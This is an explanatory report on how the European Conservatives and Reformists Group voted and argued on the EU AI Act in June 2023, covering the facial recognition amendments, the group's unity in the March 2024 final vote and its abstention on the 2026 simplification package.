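# The ECR Group and the European Parliament's June 2023 vote on the AI Act

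## What was Parliament deciding on 14 June 2023, and what was the ECR Group?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks to people and bans those that pose the greatest risks. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted in Strasbourg on the version of the law that its negotiators would take into talks with national governments. Members adopted that version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Conservatives and Reformists Group (ECR Group), a right-wing alliance of national parties, then held about 66 of the Parliament's 705 seats.

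### The road to the vote

A law of this kind needs the consent of both the Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft, and it presented this one in April 2021. According to *Artificial intelligence act*, an overview by the Parliament's research service, the draft sorted AI systems into four tiers by risk. It would ban some systems and hold high-risk ones to strict requirements, for instance on testing and training data. Limited-risk systems would only have transparency duties, and the rest would face little or no regulation.

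The governments agreed their common position in the Council in December 2022. They narrowed the definition of an AI system and excluded military, defence and national security uses from the law. They also added an exemption from the high-risk tier for systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks.

The Parliament took longer. Two of its committees shared the bill, and each had a rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through Parliament. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left S&D group, was rapporteur for the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, for the civil liberties committee. Groups without a rapporteur on a bill appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow it and negotiate for them. On 11 May 2023 the two committees adopted a joint draft by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according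 to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

That draft then went to the plenary, the full assembly of members, which could still amend it. Under the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), a political group or one-twentieth of all members may propose amendments until a deadline set by the President of the Parliament. For the AI Act the deadline was 7 June. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) Group, the largest in the Parliament, proposed amendments adding exceptions to the committees' ban on live facial recognition. Members debated the Act on 13 June and voted the next day. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric* reported that the first trilogue, a negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission on the final wording of a law, began on the evening of the vote.

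### What the vote did in law

Members' votes on 14 June did not make the AI Act law. Under Rule 59(4), in the wording published by the European Parliament (2021), members vote first on the amendments and then on the whole draft as amended. If the draft passes, the President normally announces that the first reading is over, and the Parliament's position goes to the Council. However, a rapporteur, among others, may propose sending the file back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. If members agree, the first reading stays open.

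Tudorache made that request as soon as the result was in. "In fact, we start tonight," he told the chamber, according to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023), and members approved the referral. Before the vote, he had asked them to give the two rapporteurs "a powerful mandate". The vote gave Benifei and Tudorache a mandate to negotiate from the amended text, but it did not commit anyone to accepting the outcome.

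Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, the EU's official record of the procedure, gives 13 March 2024 as the date of the Parliament's first-reading position and 21 May 2024 as the date of the Council's approval. The presidents of the two institutions signed the act on 13 June 2024, almost a year after the Strasbourg vote. Because Parliament's two votes were on different texts and had different consequences, a member could support the mandate in June 2023 and oppose the finished law in March 2024, or the reverse, without being inconsistent.

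### The text that Parliament adopted

The amended text kept the Commission's tiers but changed what fell into them. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official publication of the amendments, adds several prohibited practices to the 2021 draft, including predictive policing based on profiling, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV, and emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and schools. Members also narrowed the high-risk tier. A system used in one of the listed sensitive areas would count as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights (or, for some infrastructure, to the environment). A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. Members added rules for foundation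 models, which are trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks. Suppliers would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models before selling them in the EU. Suppliers of generative systems such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that content is AI-generated, guard against illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted training data, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. To help developers, the text exempted research and most open-source components and provided for public authorities to set up regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which companies can test a system under supervision before putting it on the market.

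### Real-time and post remote biometric identification

The sharpest disagreement in the plenary concerned two uses of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data, such as an image of the face, with a database. The operator does not know in advance whether a given person will be present. The definition excludes verification, where a system checks one person against that person's own stored data, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face.

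Identification is "real-time" when capturing the data, comparing it and identifying the person all happen without significant delay, as when a camera at a station entrance checks every passing face against a police watchlist. Short delays still count as real-time, since otherwise an operator could avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes. "Post" remote biometric identification is the same process carried out later on recorded footage. For example, investigators might search last week's station video for a suspect.

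The Commission had proposed to ban real-time identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police could have used it to search for victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. Each use would have needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in an emergency, and each member state could have decided whether to allow such uses at all. The Parliament's text removed the exceptions and the authorisation procedure. It also removed the words limiting the ban to law enforcement, so the ban covered private operators too.

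Members treated recorded footage less strictly than live footage. Police could still identify people in it with judicial authorisation, where this was strictly necessary for a targeted search connected to a specific serious crime that had already taken place. Agence Europe slightly overstated the result when it described a ban on identification both in real time and after the fact. The same article quoted Tudorache explaining that the technology remained available with the explicit authorisation of the courts, which is what the amendment provides for recorded footage.

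### The ECR Group in June 2023

Political groups in the European Parliament are alliances of national parties, and members sit by group rather than by country. The ECR Group was founded in June 2009, and the British Conservatives dominated it for years before leaving with Brexit. In April 2023 the group admitted two members of the Finns Party and announced that it would have 66 members, a little over nine per cent of the chamber, once the change became official. Its co-chairs were Nicola Procaccini of Italy and Ryszard Legutko of Poland.

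Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) supplied the largest delegation. The other main parties were Brothers of Italy, Spain's Vox and the Sweden Democrats, according to the Illiberalism Studies Program's *The European Conservatives and Reformists in the European Parliament*. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Would a shift to the right in the elections lead to a* (2024) notes that Brothers of Italy was the party of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and that PiS governed Poland until autumn 2023. So the group's two best-known parties also had ministers in the Council, with which the Parliament was about to negotiate the AI Act.

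Descriptions differ on how far to the right the group stood. The ECR Group calls itself centre-right and conservative, and says it wants a middle course between "more Europe" and "no Europe". The Jacques Delors Institute calls it national-conservative. The Illiberalism Studies Program describes it as a big tent for largely right-wing to far-right parties, and regards the centre-right label as a respectable cover. These labels are little guide to AI policy, but they suggest a group held together by a view of national sovereignty, with plenty of room for its parties to differ on technology, business and policing.

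The group's shadow rapporteurs on the AI Act were Kosma Złotowski of Poland, in the internal market committee, and Rob Rooken of the Netherlands, in the civil liberties committee. Their interests matched their committees' responsibilities. After the committee vote, in the ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, Złotowski welcomed the regulatory sandboxes and the help for small companies, and argued that Europe needed AI to raise its productivity. Rooken commented on the speed of AI development and citizens' fundamental rights.

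### How members vote, and what the record shows

Before a voting session, each group normally gives its members a list with a recommended vote on every item. These recommendations are influential because few members can study hundreds of amendments on their own, but they have no legal force. Under Rule 2 of the European Parliament's rules, members exercise their mandate freely and independently and may not receive binding instructions. Under Rule 186, they must vote individually and in person. Some members may therefore vote against a compromise that their own group's shadow rapporteur negotiated and recommended.

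The rules also allow each member to explain a final vote, either in writing in up to 200 words or by speaking for one minute, and allow a group to speak for two minutes. A single member's explanation is evidence of that member's view, and it shows the group's position only if the member was speaking for the group.

The AI Act needed a majority of the votes cast, which exclude abstentions. On 14 June, 527 members voted for or against, so 264 votes in favour would have been enough. Even if all 93 abstaining members had voted against, the text would have passed by 499 to 121. Abstaining was thus a way to withhold support without trying to block the mandate. About 85 seats have no recorded choice, which is not the same as an abstention.

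The voting method determines whether there is a public record of how each member voted. The default is a show of hands, which leaves no list of names. If members vote electronically without a roll call, the Parliament records only the totals. In a roll-call vote, it publishes each member's choice by name, arranged by political group, with the minutes of the sitting. The final vote on a report is always by roll call. For an amendment, a political group or one-twentieth of the members must request a roll call in writing, normally by the evening before the vote.

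The same people can ask for a package of amendments to be broken up. Otherwise, the President puts a committee's amendments to the vote as a block, which is very large for a text this long. A separate vote takes one amendment out of the block. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), a list compiled by a website that tracks voting in the Parliament, includes a separate vote on Amendment 227, the provision on recorded footage. A split vote divides a single amendment into parts, so that members can accept one part and reject another. In the same list, "494/2" refers to the second part of Amendment 494. Both kinds of vote help in studying a group's position, because a vote on the whole block reveals very little about what its members thought of any one clause.

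Members sometimes press the wrong button. They can have a correction noted beside the roll-call results, but the announced result stands. Two careful counts of the same group's votes can therefore differ by a member or so, depending on whether they include the corrections.

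## How did ECR members vote on the negotiating position as a whole?

The published annexes to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) list how each ECR member voted in the final roll call of 14 June 2023. Searches for the ECR part of that list were unsuccessful, and the group gave no figures in its statement on the vote. This section therefore omits the numbers of ECR members who voted for, voted against, abstained or were absent, and the split between national delegations.

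The totals for the whole chamber show that most ECR members did not vote against the negotiating position, but not whether most supported it. Only 28 members from all groups voted against the text, so at least 38 of the ECR Group's 66 or so members did not. Those 38 could have supported it, abstained or missed the vote, since 93 members across the chamber abstained and about 85 have no recorded choice.

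ECR members voted 38 for and 8 against, with 13 abstentions, on the finished law on 13 March 2024. That vote is easy to confuse with the June 2023 vote on the negotiating position because HowTheyVote.eu lists both under the same report number, A9-0188/2023.

### The committee vote of 11 May 2023

The closest vote with names attached took place about five weeks earlier, when the internal market and civil liberties committees voted jointly on the draft. Five ECR members took part, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023):

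| Member | Country | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Rooken | Netherlands | For |
| Jadwiga Wiśniewska | Poland | For |
| Kosma Złotowski | Poland | For |
| Eugen Jurzyca | Slovakia | Against |
| Vincenzo Sofo | Italy | Abstained |

The roll-call sheet lists 83 names in favour overall, while Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* and the Parliament's press release both give 84. The missing supporter could belong to any group, including the ECR.

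Three of the five ECR members on the committees voted for the text, but two of them, Złotowski and Rooken, were the group's shadow rapporteurs, who had spent months negotiating the draft and had an obvious reason to support it. The other three split evenly, with one for, one against and one abstaining. The five were a small and unrepresentative sample of the group's 66 members, and none came from Vox or the Sweden Democrats, two of its main parties.

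Identity and Democracy (ID), a nationalist group further to the right, also split. The four French members voted for the draft and the five members from other countries abstained. Besides Jurzyca, four members of The Left and two Swedish members of the EPP voted against it, so members evidently could oppose the draft for very different reasons.

Without the names from the June vote, it is unclear whether the ECR split the same way as in committee. The two votes are comparable because members were voting on essentially the same text. Table.Media, a German news service, reported the day after the plenary vote that the committees' version had not changed further. The only evidence is what the five members who had voted in committee said around the time of the plenary vote. Rooken told the chamber on 13 June that he supported the bill, Złotowski endorsed it the same day in the group's name, and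 Jurzyca submitted a critical written statement, all consistent with their committee votes. Wiśniewska and Sofo neither spoke in the debate nor submitted a written statement. Nothing suggests that any of the five changed their mind between the two votes, but this doesn't establish how they voted, and about 61 other ECR members had not voted on the text before the plenary.

### Why members supported the text

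Six ECR members spoke in the debate on 13 June and two more submitted written statements, all published in the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Only Złotowski spoke on behalf of the group. He compared digital technology to a medicine that could treat many of humanity's problems but had side effects. He thought AI could bring far more benefits than problems if people used it with an understanding of the risks.

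Złotowski said the ECR cared most about balancing new administrative duties for companies, especially small and medium-sized European technology firms, with adequate protection for consumers and citizens. He thanked the rapporteurs for finding that "delicate compromise" and said Europe needed the rules as soon as possible to control and understand AI. He also wanted a global partnership on trustworthy AI, since EU rules would not be enough. He did not say explicitly how the group would vote, but he hoped the next day would bring another step towards the law.

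Other Polish members made similar arguments. Adam Bielan said the group had pressed for a framework consistent with existing EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and for regulatory sandboxes for small companies and start-ups in every member state. He said the final compromise included both. Karol Karski argued in a written statement that no law yet set safety requirements for AI systems or governed how companies developed them and put them on the market. He thought the Parliament's draft filled this gap and struck the right balance between companies' new duties and safety, consumer rights and freedom of research.

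Beata Mazurek was more interested in what the law might do for Polish industry. She argued that AI gave Polish companies a chance to leap ahead, because it is much easier to build a strong position in an emerging industry. She wanted legislation that guaranteed safety and fundamental rights without holding the technology back, because otherwise Europe would fall behind in global innovation.

Elżbieta Kruk, also from Poland, supported regulation for a different reason. She cited researchers' warnings that developers were deploying ever more powerful systems that nobody, including their builders, could fully control. She also mentioned a recent open letter, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and technology executives, about the risks of systems with human-competitive intelligence. Kruk called the rules badly needed and hoped that other parts of the world would adopt similar ones, but she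 did not mention competitiveness. "We cannot risk losing control of our civilisation," she concluded, in Polish.

Rooken supported the bill even though he said he usually opposed EU legislation. He made an exception because it protected people's rights, including, he hoped, their right not to have cameras identify them in public. He compared AI to a flood coming towards Europe and said that nobody could turn it back, but legislators could build a dyke.

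*Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*, a statement the ECR Group published after the vote on 14 June, welcomed the text and listed the ECR demands it included: incentives for research, support for small technology companies, a stronger role for sandboxes and transparency duties for AI in high-risk areas. Złotowski was slightly less enthusiastic, calling the text "a good starting point for further amendments", particularly in areas that mattered for innovation. He argued that technology would always move faster than anyone's ability to control it, but that Europe still needed a legal framework to protect consumers and make companies and public institutions accountable.

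The group had used much the same language in May, when it called the text a good starting point after the committee vote and Złotowski said the law would need reviewing and updating as it developed. The leadership's support was therefore sincere, but limited to backing the text as a basis for negotiations, which it wanted to produce a law friendlier to business.

### Doubts and objections

Carlo Fidanza of Brothers of Italy was less enthusiastic than the Polish speakers. He said that people who thought the EU had gone too far too soon were perhaps right, but that it was important to establish the principle that technology must serve people, especially a technology that could have dehumanising effects. He approved of a law that recognised different levels of danger and protected intellectual property, privacy and consumers, as well as values such as freedom of expression and human dignity.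 He also wanted to leave room to govern future advances, because otherwise Europe might soon be chasing global rivals that had moved faster. He did not say how he or his party would vote, and his speech was consistent with either a vote in favour or an abstention. Sofo, also of Brothers of Italy, had abstained in committee.

The clearest objection came from Jurzyca, the one ECR member to vote against the draft in committee. In his written statement, he said that AI could greatly increase productivity and was already useful in education, health care and law. But he worried that the EU invested far less in it than the United States or China, which made the quality of EU regulation all the more important. He claimed that the United Kingdom had designed rules costing a tenth as much as the EU's, and that these were based on principles such as fairness and transparency, while the EU's were more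 detailed and less flexible. As an example, he cited the duty on companies to look after their employees' AI literacy.

Jurzyca gave no source for the tenfold difference, and the two approaches he compared were not quite equivalent. By June 2023 the British government had published a white paper in which it asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles, while the Parliament was amending a binding law with its own prohibitions and duties. A set of principles will naturally look cheaper than such a law. Still, his objection does not depend on the exact ratio. Sandboxes can make it easier for a company to test a product, but they do not remove the duties that apply once the product is on the market. If those duties cost more than they are worth, the concessions that Bielan and Karski welcomed would not fix the problem.

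Jurzyca and Złotowski had much the same concern about the burden on companies, but they disagreed about whether the compromise had got that burden right. Jurzyca dissented over that question, and his statement did not reject AI regulation altogether.

None of the eight ECR members who spoke in the debate said they would vote against the text or abstain. This does not show that the group was united, because five of the eight were Polish (the others were Rooken, Fidanza and Jurzyca) and nobody from Vox or the Sweden Democrats spoke. If members of those two parties withheld their support the next day, their reasons cannot be inferred from the debate.

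### Measuring how united the group was

Political scientists often summarise a group's unity in a vote with the agreement index:

(M − ½(T − M)) / T

T is the number of members who voted for, voted against or abstained, and M is the largest of those three counts. The formula subtracts half of the remaining votes and abstentions from M, then divides the result by T. The index is 1 if all members vote the same way, 0.25 if they split evenly between two of the three options, and 0 if they split evenly among all three.

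Three of the five ECR members in the committee vote were in the largest camp. Subtracting half the number of members outside that camp gives an index of (3 − 1) / 5, or 0.40. With so few members, a single vote changes the index a lot. It would have been 0.70 if Sofo had voted for the draft, and 0.10 if Wiśniewska had abstained. Leaving out the two shadow rapporteurs gives 0. The index for the June plenary cannot be calculated without the group's counts of votes for, votes against and abstentions.

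The final vote of 13 March 2024 provides a much larger sample. Agence Europe (2024) put the result at 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, on the agreement that the negotiators had reached after a last trilogue of 37 hours. Applying the formula to the group counts from HowTheyVote.eu gives the following results:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
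| S&D | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| EPP | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.86 |
| Renew | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 0.85 |
| ID | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 0.66 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 0.59 |
| ECR | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 0.47 |

The ECR was the least united of the seven groups, and much less united than the larger, centre-right EPP. Its members made up less than a tenth of those voting but accounted for 8 of the 46 votes against and 13 of the 49 abstentions.

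The index measures how united a group was but not which way it voted, so The Left, which mostly opposed the law, scores a little higher than the ECR, which mostly supported it. It also treats an abstention the same as a vote against when both fall outside the group's largest camp. It leaves out members who did not vote, whether they were ill or avoiding an awkward choice. The index is therefore best read alongside the vote shares: 64 per cent of the ECR members who took part voted for the law, 22 per cent abstained and 14 per cent opposed it.

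### Who changed sides by March 2024?

Across the whole chamber, support was 24 votes higher in March 2024 than in June 2023. Opposition rose from 28 to 46, and abstentions fell from 93 to 49. Presumably some members who had abstained on the negotiating position had made up their minds about the finished law, though attendance also differed between the two days. Without the names from the June vote, it is impossible to tell which ECR members changed their votes, or how.

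No Polish or Italian member of any group voted against the law in March, according to HowTheyVote.eu's national totals, so all eight ECR opponents came from other countries. Złotowski, Wiśniewska and Sofo therefore cannot have been among them. Only one Polish member from any group abstained, so the Polish ECR members who voted must have been almost unanimous in favour, which fits their speeches nine months earlier.

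It is less clear how the ECR's Italian members voted. Seven Italian members abstained, but the totals do not separate Brothers of Italy from other Italian parties, so Sofo's committee abstention could have been a personal choice or an early sign of wider doubts. Even if all seven Italians and the one Polish abstainer belonged to the ECR, at least five of the group's 13 abstentions came from members from other countries. Mazaly Aguilar of Spain was one of those members.

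No ECR member is known to have explained changing sides, so any account of their motives would be guesswork. The negotiators had by then agreed to limit police use of biometric identification, where the Parliament had wanted a broader ban. That might have won over a member who cared most about policing, though it could also have put off one who cared most about privacy. Members worried about costs, like Jurzyca, also had the business rules to consider.

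### The abstention of June 2026

The group faced the same questions again two years after the law's adoption, when the Parliament voted on the AI Omnibus, a package to simplify the law. The package postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to give the industry time to develop the necessary standards. It also banned AI applications that create nude images of people without their consent. The European elections of June 2024 had changed the group's membership since the 2023 vote.

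Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe (*European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*) that members adopted the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In the debate the day before, Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, had announced that the group would abstain. The group thought the package did not go far enough in either simplifying the rules or supporting the development of AI. Parliament never voted on the amendments the ECR had tabled because a majority backed the compromise that the internal market committee had already approved.

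The group had made similar complaints in 2023. Złotowski had accepted the Parliament's text as a balance between companies' duties and public protection, while hoping for changes that would help innovation. By 2026 the group thought even a law written to lighten those duties did not go far enough, a view closer to Jurzyca's objection than to Bielan's praise for the original compromise.

Abstaining was also milder than the approach of the Patriots for Europe, another right-wing group, which tried to have the provisional agreement rejected outright and lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández did not break down the final result by group. The 174 abstentions are compatible with ECR members having followed Müller's announcement, but how many did is unconfirmed.

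## How did ECR members vote on the amendments, above all on live facial recognition?

Parliament rejected every EPP amendment that would have let police use live facial recognition, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Whether ECR members helped defeat them is unconfirmed. Agence Europe, the ECR Group and The European Conservative, a right-leaning magazine, covered the vote, but none gave totals for these amendments or a breakdown by group. The best evidence of ECR opinion is the debate of 13 June, in which one ECR member, Rob Rooken, argued against any exceptions to the ban and nobody from the group argued for them.

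Members voted on the disputed amendments by roll call. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 14 czerwca 2023 r* (2024), the Polish edition of the official minutes, lists 29 roll calls on the AI Act, 28 on amendments or parts of the text and one for the final vote. Between 12.26 and 12.50, members held 58 recorded votes on nine items. At that speed, most members presumably followed their group's voting list unless they had decided beforehand to depart from it.

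### Three versions of the ban

The Commission, the committees and the EPP all wanted a general ban on live facial recognition in public places, but they disagreed about exceptions. The Commission's draft let police use the technology to find victims of crime, prevent imminent threats and locate suspects in serious crimes. The committees removed all three exceptions, and the EPP then proposed to restore them. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, said in the debate that the group's version would let police use facial recognition to find missing children, prevent terrorist acts and arrest people for offences punishable by at least three years in prison.

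Members could get those exceptions into the text in two ways. The first was to reject amendments 220 to 223, which contained the committees' changes to the clause on real-time identification. Parliament amends the Commission's draft, so rejecting these changes would have kept the Commission's wording, including its exceptions. The second was to leave the ban as it was and add a new provision beside it.

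Two amendments in HowTheyVote.eu's list of recorded votes fit the second approach. Amendment 801 would have added an article directly after Article 5, which contains the Act's prohibitions. Amendment 800 would have added a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) after the one in which the Commission called real-time identification by police particularly intrusive. The list doesn't show which members or groups proposed each amendment, so attributing these two to the EPP is an inference from their intended place in the text. Amendment 804 is a less likely candidate because it concerned the clause on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics.

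The adopted text bans real-time identification without exceptions, so Amendments 220 to 223 must have passed. It also keeps Amendment 227, which allows police to search recorded footage with a court's approval.

### The case for exceptions, and the replies

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, made the EPP's main argument in the debate (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). He said that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing, so police needed every available tool. The figure is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that live facial recognition would find such children in time. That would depend on whether there were cameras in the right places and how quickly police could load a photograph and obtain approval.

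EPP members described the exceptions slightly differently. Andreas Schwab of Germany told the chamber that there were only two, for missing children and terrorism. Lenaers and Didier both added a third, for serious crime. The third is by far the broadest, because police are always looking for suspects but only occasionally search for missing children or receive warnings of an attack.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA group, objected that courts always have thousands of people on wanted lists, so an exception for wanted people would in practice permit permanent surveillance. To find one suspect, a camera must scan everyone who walks past. Requiring a judge's approval limits whom the police may look for, but it does not reduce the number of faces scanned.

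Breyer also claimed that up to 99 per cent of the suspicions such systems raised were false. He gave no source, but a figure like that can arise when few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose a system wrongly flags one passer-by in every thousand, and 100,000 people walk through a station, one of whom is a wanted man. Even if the system always recognises him, it will also flag about 100 innocent people, so about 99 per cent of its alerts will be wrong. Better software would reduce the number of errors, and officers could check each match before stopping anyone, but the share of false alarms still rises as targets become rarer.

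Petar Vitanov, speaking for the S&D group, said that the EPP's amendments would make the bans "meaningless". He argued that criminals would find ways to avoid the cameras while innocent people would suffer, and that the technology was prone to racial bias. As an illustration, he described a Pentagon test in which eight soldiers fooled an AI system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes or dressing up as a tree, but that system was meant to detect human beings, which is a different task from matching a face to a photograph.

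Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, offered a compromise that was already in the committees' text. It would let police identify people in recorded footage, under a judge's control, after a crime had taken place. This would help in many abduction cases, though more slowly than a live search. It would not help find a child who had got lost, because there would be no crime to investigate.

### Did the EPP break the committee deal?

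Members also argued about whether the EPP should have proposed the amendments at all. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens/EFA group asked Schwab whether it was right to stab his own negotiators in the back. Clare Daly of The Left accused the EPP of "reneging on the hard hours of negotiation at committee".

Schwab replied that the EPP had asked for separate votes on the exceptions from the start, including in committee. Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote* supports him, reporting that the EPP had long opposed the ban on real-time identification and that members had held a separate vote on it. The EPP lost in committee on 11 May, then made a narrower request.

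The EPP's views were therefore no surprise, but a group can openly disagree with a clause and still promise not to reopen it. The European Conservative reported that the groups had agreed not to propose new amendments, and that the EPP submitted its own after this agreement had broken down. The magazine gave no details of what the groups had promised or who ended the agreement, so its report doesn't show whether the EPP broke its word.

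Opinion did not divide neatly between left and right. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian from the liberal Renew group, opposed a complete ban and wanted courts to be able to authorise live facial recognition for especially serious crimes. Alessandro Panza of Identity and Democracy (ID) urged members not to be afraid of using AI against terrorism. Markus Buchheit, also of ID, disagreed, telling The European Conservative that support for the technology showed how authoritarian many EPP members had become. ECR members could have been similarly divided.

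### What ECR members said about it

Rooken, who gave the only ECR speech on the dispute, said he opposed biometric identification in public, both in real time and afterwards. He argued that exceptions always lead to more exceptions, starting with terrorists or missing children, then extending to serious crime, then to other suspects, until an AI system has everyone under surveillance. He asked members not to agree to the exceptions.

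Each exception makes the next one easier to justify, if only because the cameras and software are already in place. But police could not have widened the list on their own, since adding an exception to Article 5 would have required another EU law, with the consent of Parliament and the Council. Rooken's argument therefore depends on what future politicians would do, and someone who trusted them more than he did could reasonably reject it.

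Rooken's position was also stricter than the committees' text, which he supported. He opposed identification after the event, but the text allowed it with a court's approval. Presumably he backed the text because he thought it better than the versions the Commission and the Council wanted.

After the vote, Rooken repeated part of his argument in the ECR Group's statement. He hoped that the Council would share Parliament's concerns about real-time identification, and said that the EU should "not allow the use of facial recognition in public spaces". These words carry more weight than a speech by a single member because the group published them, but they are still Rooken's. The part of the statement written in the group's own name does not mention biometric identification.

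Elżbieta Kruk of Poland mentioned biometric identification more briefly, listing it with social scoring and subliminal manipulation among the uses of AI that the Act prohibited. She said the Act would guarantee safety and fundamental rights. She seemed to support the ban, but didn't say whether police should have exceptions. The Commission's draft also prohibited real-time identification as a general rule, so her description could fit either version.

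The other six ECR contributors did not discuss biometric identification. Carlo Fidanza of Brothers of Italy came closest when he listed privacy and security among the values that nobody should undermine. He did not respond to Benifei, who had opened the debate by criticising "worrying words" from several interior ministers, including Italy's Matteo Piantedosi, who served in the government led by Fidanza's party.

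Kosma Złotowski, who spoke for the group, did not mention the subject either. His silence does not mean he was neutral, because speakers with two or three minutes to discuss a very long law tend to choose points that unite their group. Deirdre Clune, who spoke for the EPP, said nothing about the exceptions, although her group had proposed them and several of her colleagues spent their speaking time defending them.

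Other ECR members may have disagreed with Rooken. PiS and Brothers of Italy had ministers in the Council, and Rooken told the chamber that the Council wanted exceptions. EPP members from Spain and Sweden spoke in favour of the exceptions, but nobody from Vox or the Sweden Democrats, the ECR's parties in those countries, spoke at all. None of this shows how any of them voted. Schwab claimed that support for a solution extended far beyond the EPP, but he didn't say which groups he meant.

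### Could the ECR have changed the result?

When a member switches sides, the margin changes by two votes. If all 66 ECR members had voted against the EPP's amendments, switching sides could have reversed a defeat by fewer than 132 votes; if only 30 had, the defeat would have had to be by fewer than 60. Without the margin and the number of ECR members on the winning side, we cannot tell whether the group was decisive.

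The size of the groups gives a rough idea of how much the EPP needed the ECR. In March 2024, the nearest date with full figures above, the EPP, ECR and ID together had 305 members, while S&D, Renew, the Greens/EFA and The Left had 351. The other 49 or so seats were vacant or held by members outside any group.

If every member of the three right-wing groups had supported the exceptions and every member of the other four had opposed them, the EPP would have lost by 46 votes before counting the members outside the groups. It would have needed nearly all of those members, or some rebels from groups such as Renew. With the ECR against it, the EPP would have had 286 votes against 419, even with ID and all the remaining seats on its side, and about 67 members would have had to switch for it to win.

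The real vote was less orderly than this, since some members were absent and ID was divided. The calculation still shows that ECR support would have been very useful to the EPP but probably not enough by itself.

### The other recorded votes

Members also held recorded votes on many other parts of the law. The amendment numbers show which provisions they concerned, though not who proposed them or how the ECR voted. These are the ones most relevant to what ECR members had said they wanted:

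| Recorded vote | Provision | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments 772, 773 and 776/790 | Article 5 | New items on the list of prohibited practices |
| Amendment 781 and part 2 of Amendment 234 | Article 6(2) | When a system used in a sensitive area counts as high-risk |
| Amendment 783 | Article 29 | Duties of organisations that use high-risk systems |
| Amendment 784 | Article 54 | Deleting the rules on reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes |

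Some of these probably came from The Left. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member, said that she and Cornelia Ernst had submitted a series of amendments, and that she could not support the law unless they passed. She objected that the committees' text did not automatically treat AI as high-risk when schools used it to decide on admissions or employers used it to hire and dismiss people. Amending Article 6(2) would be the obvious way to change this. She also wanted to ban employers from using AI to monitor workers without their consent.

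Other members wanted to restrict AI in migration control. Karen Melchior of Renew asked colleagues to stop "heartless automated migration decision-making", while Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish EPP member, hoped such proposals would fail, saying they would make it harder to guard the EU's borders. No ECR member took a side on this in the debate, but a recorded vote on the proposals would help show whether the group gave more weight to Rooken's worry about surveillance or to the stricter border control that many conservatives want.

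ECR members had repeatedly praised sandboxes as one of the group's achievements, so they had strong reason to vote against Amendment 784, which concerned sandboxes. If many supported it, that would suggest that concern about personal data outweighed the group's usual interest in helping companies.

It is also unconfirmed whether the ECR proposed any amendments in plenary. None of its eight contributors to the debate mentioned one, although Lenaers and Konečná both promoted their own groups' proposals. That makes an important ECR amendment unlikely but does not rule out a minor one. Any amendment the group did propose must have failed, since Table.Media reported that the plenary made no changes to the committees' text.

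### The exceptions in the final Act

The EPP lost the vote in June 2023, but the negotiators later put most of what it wanted into the law. Article 5 of the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, then allows it for three purposes:

| Purpose | EPP's exceptions, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Missing children | Missing people of any age, and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation |
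| Preventing harm | Terrorist attacks | Terrorist attacks, and specific and imminent threats to life or physical safety |
| Finding suspects | Offences punishable by at least three years in prison | Sixteen listed types of offence, if punishable by at least four years in prison |

The EPP column is based on Didier's and Lenaers's short descriptions, so the amendments may have been wider on the first two points. The clearest difference is in the third row, where the final Act sets a higher threshold than Didier described and adds a fixed list of offences, including murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery. Police therefore cannot use the exception for every offence that carries a long sentence.

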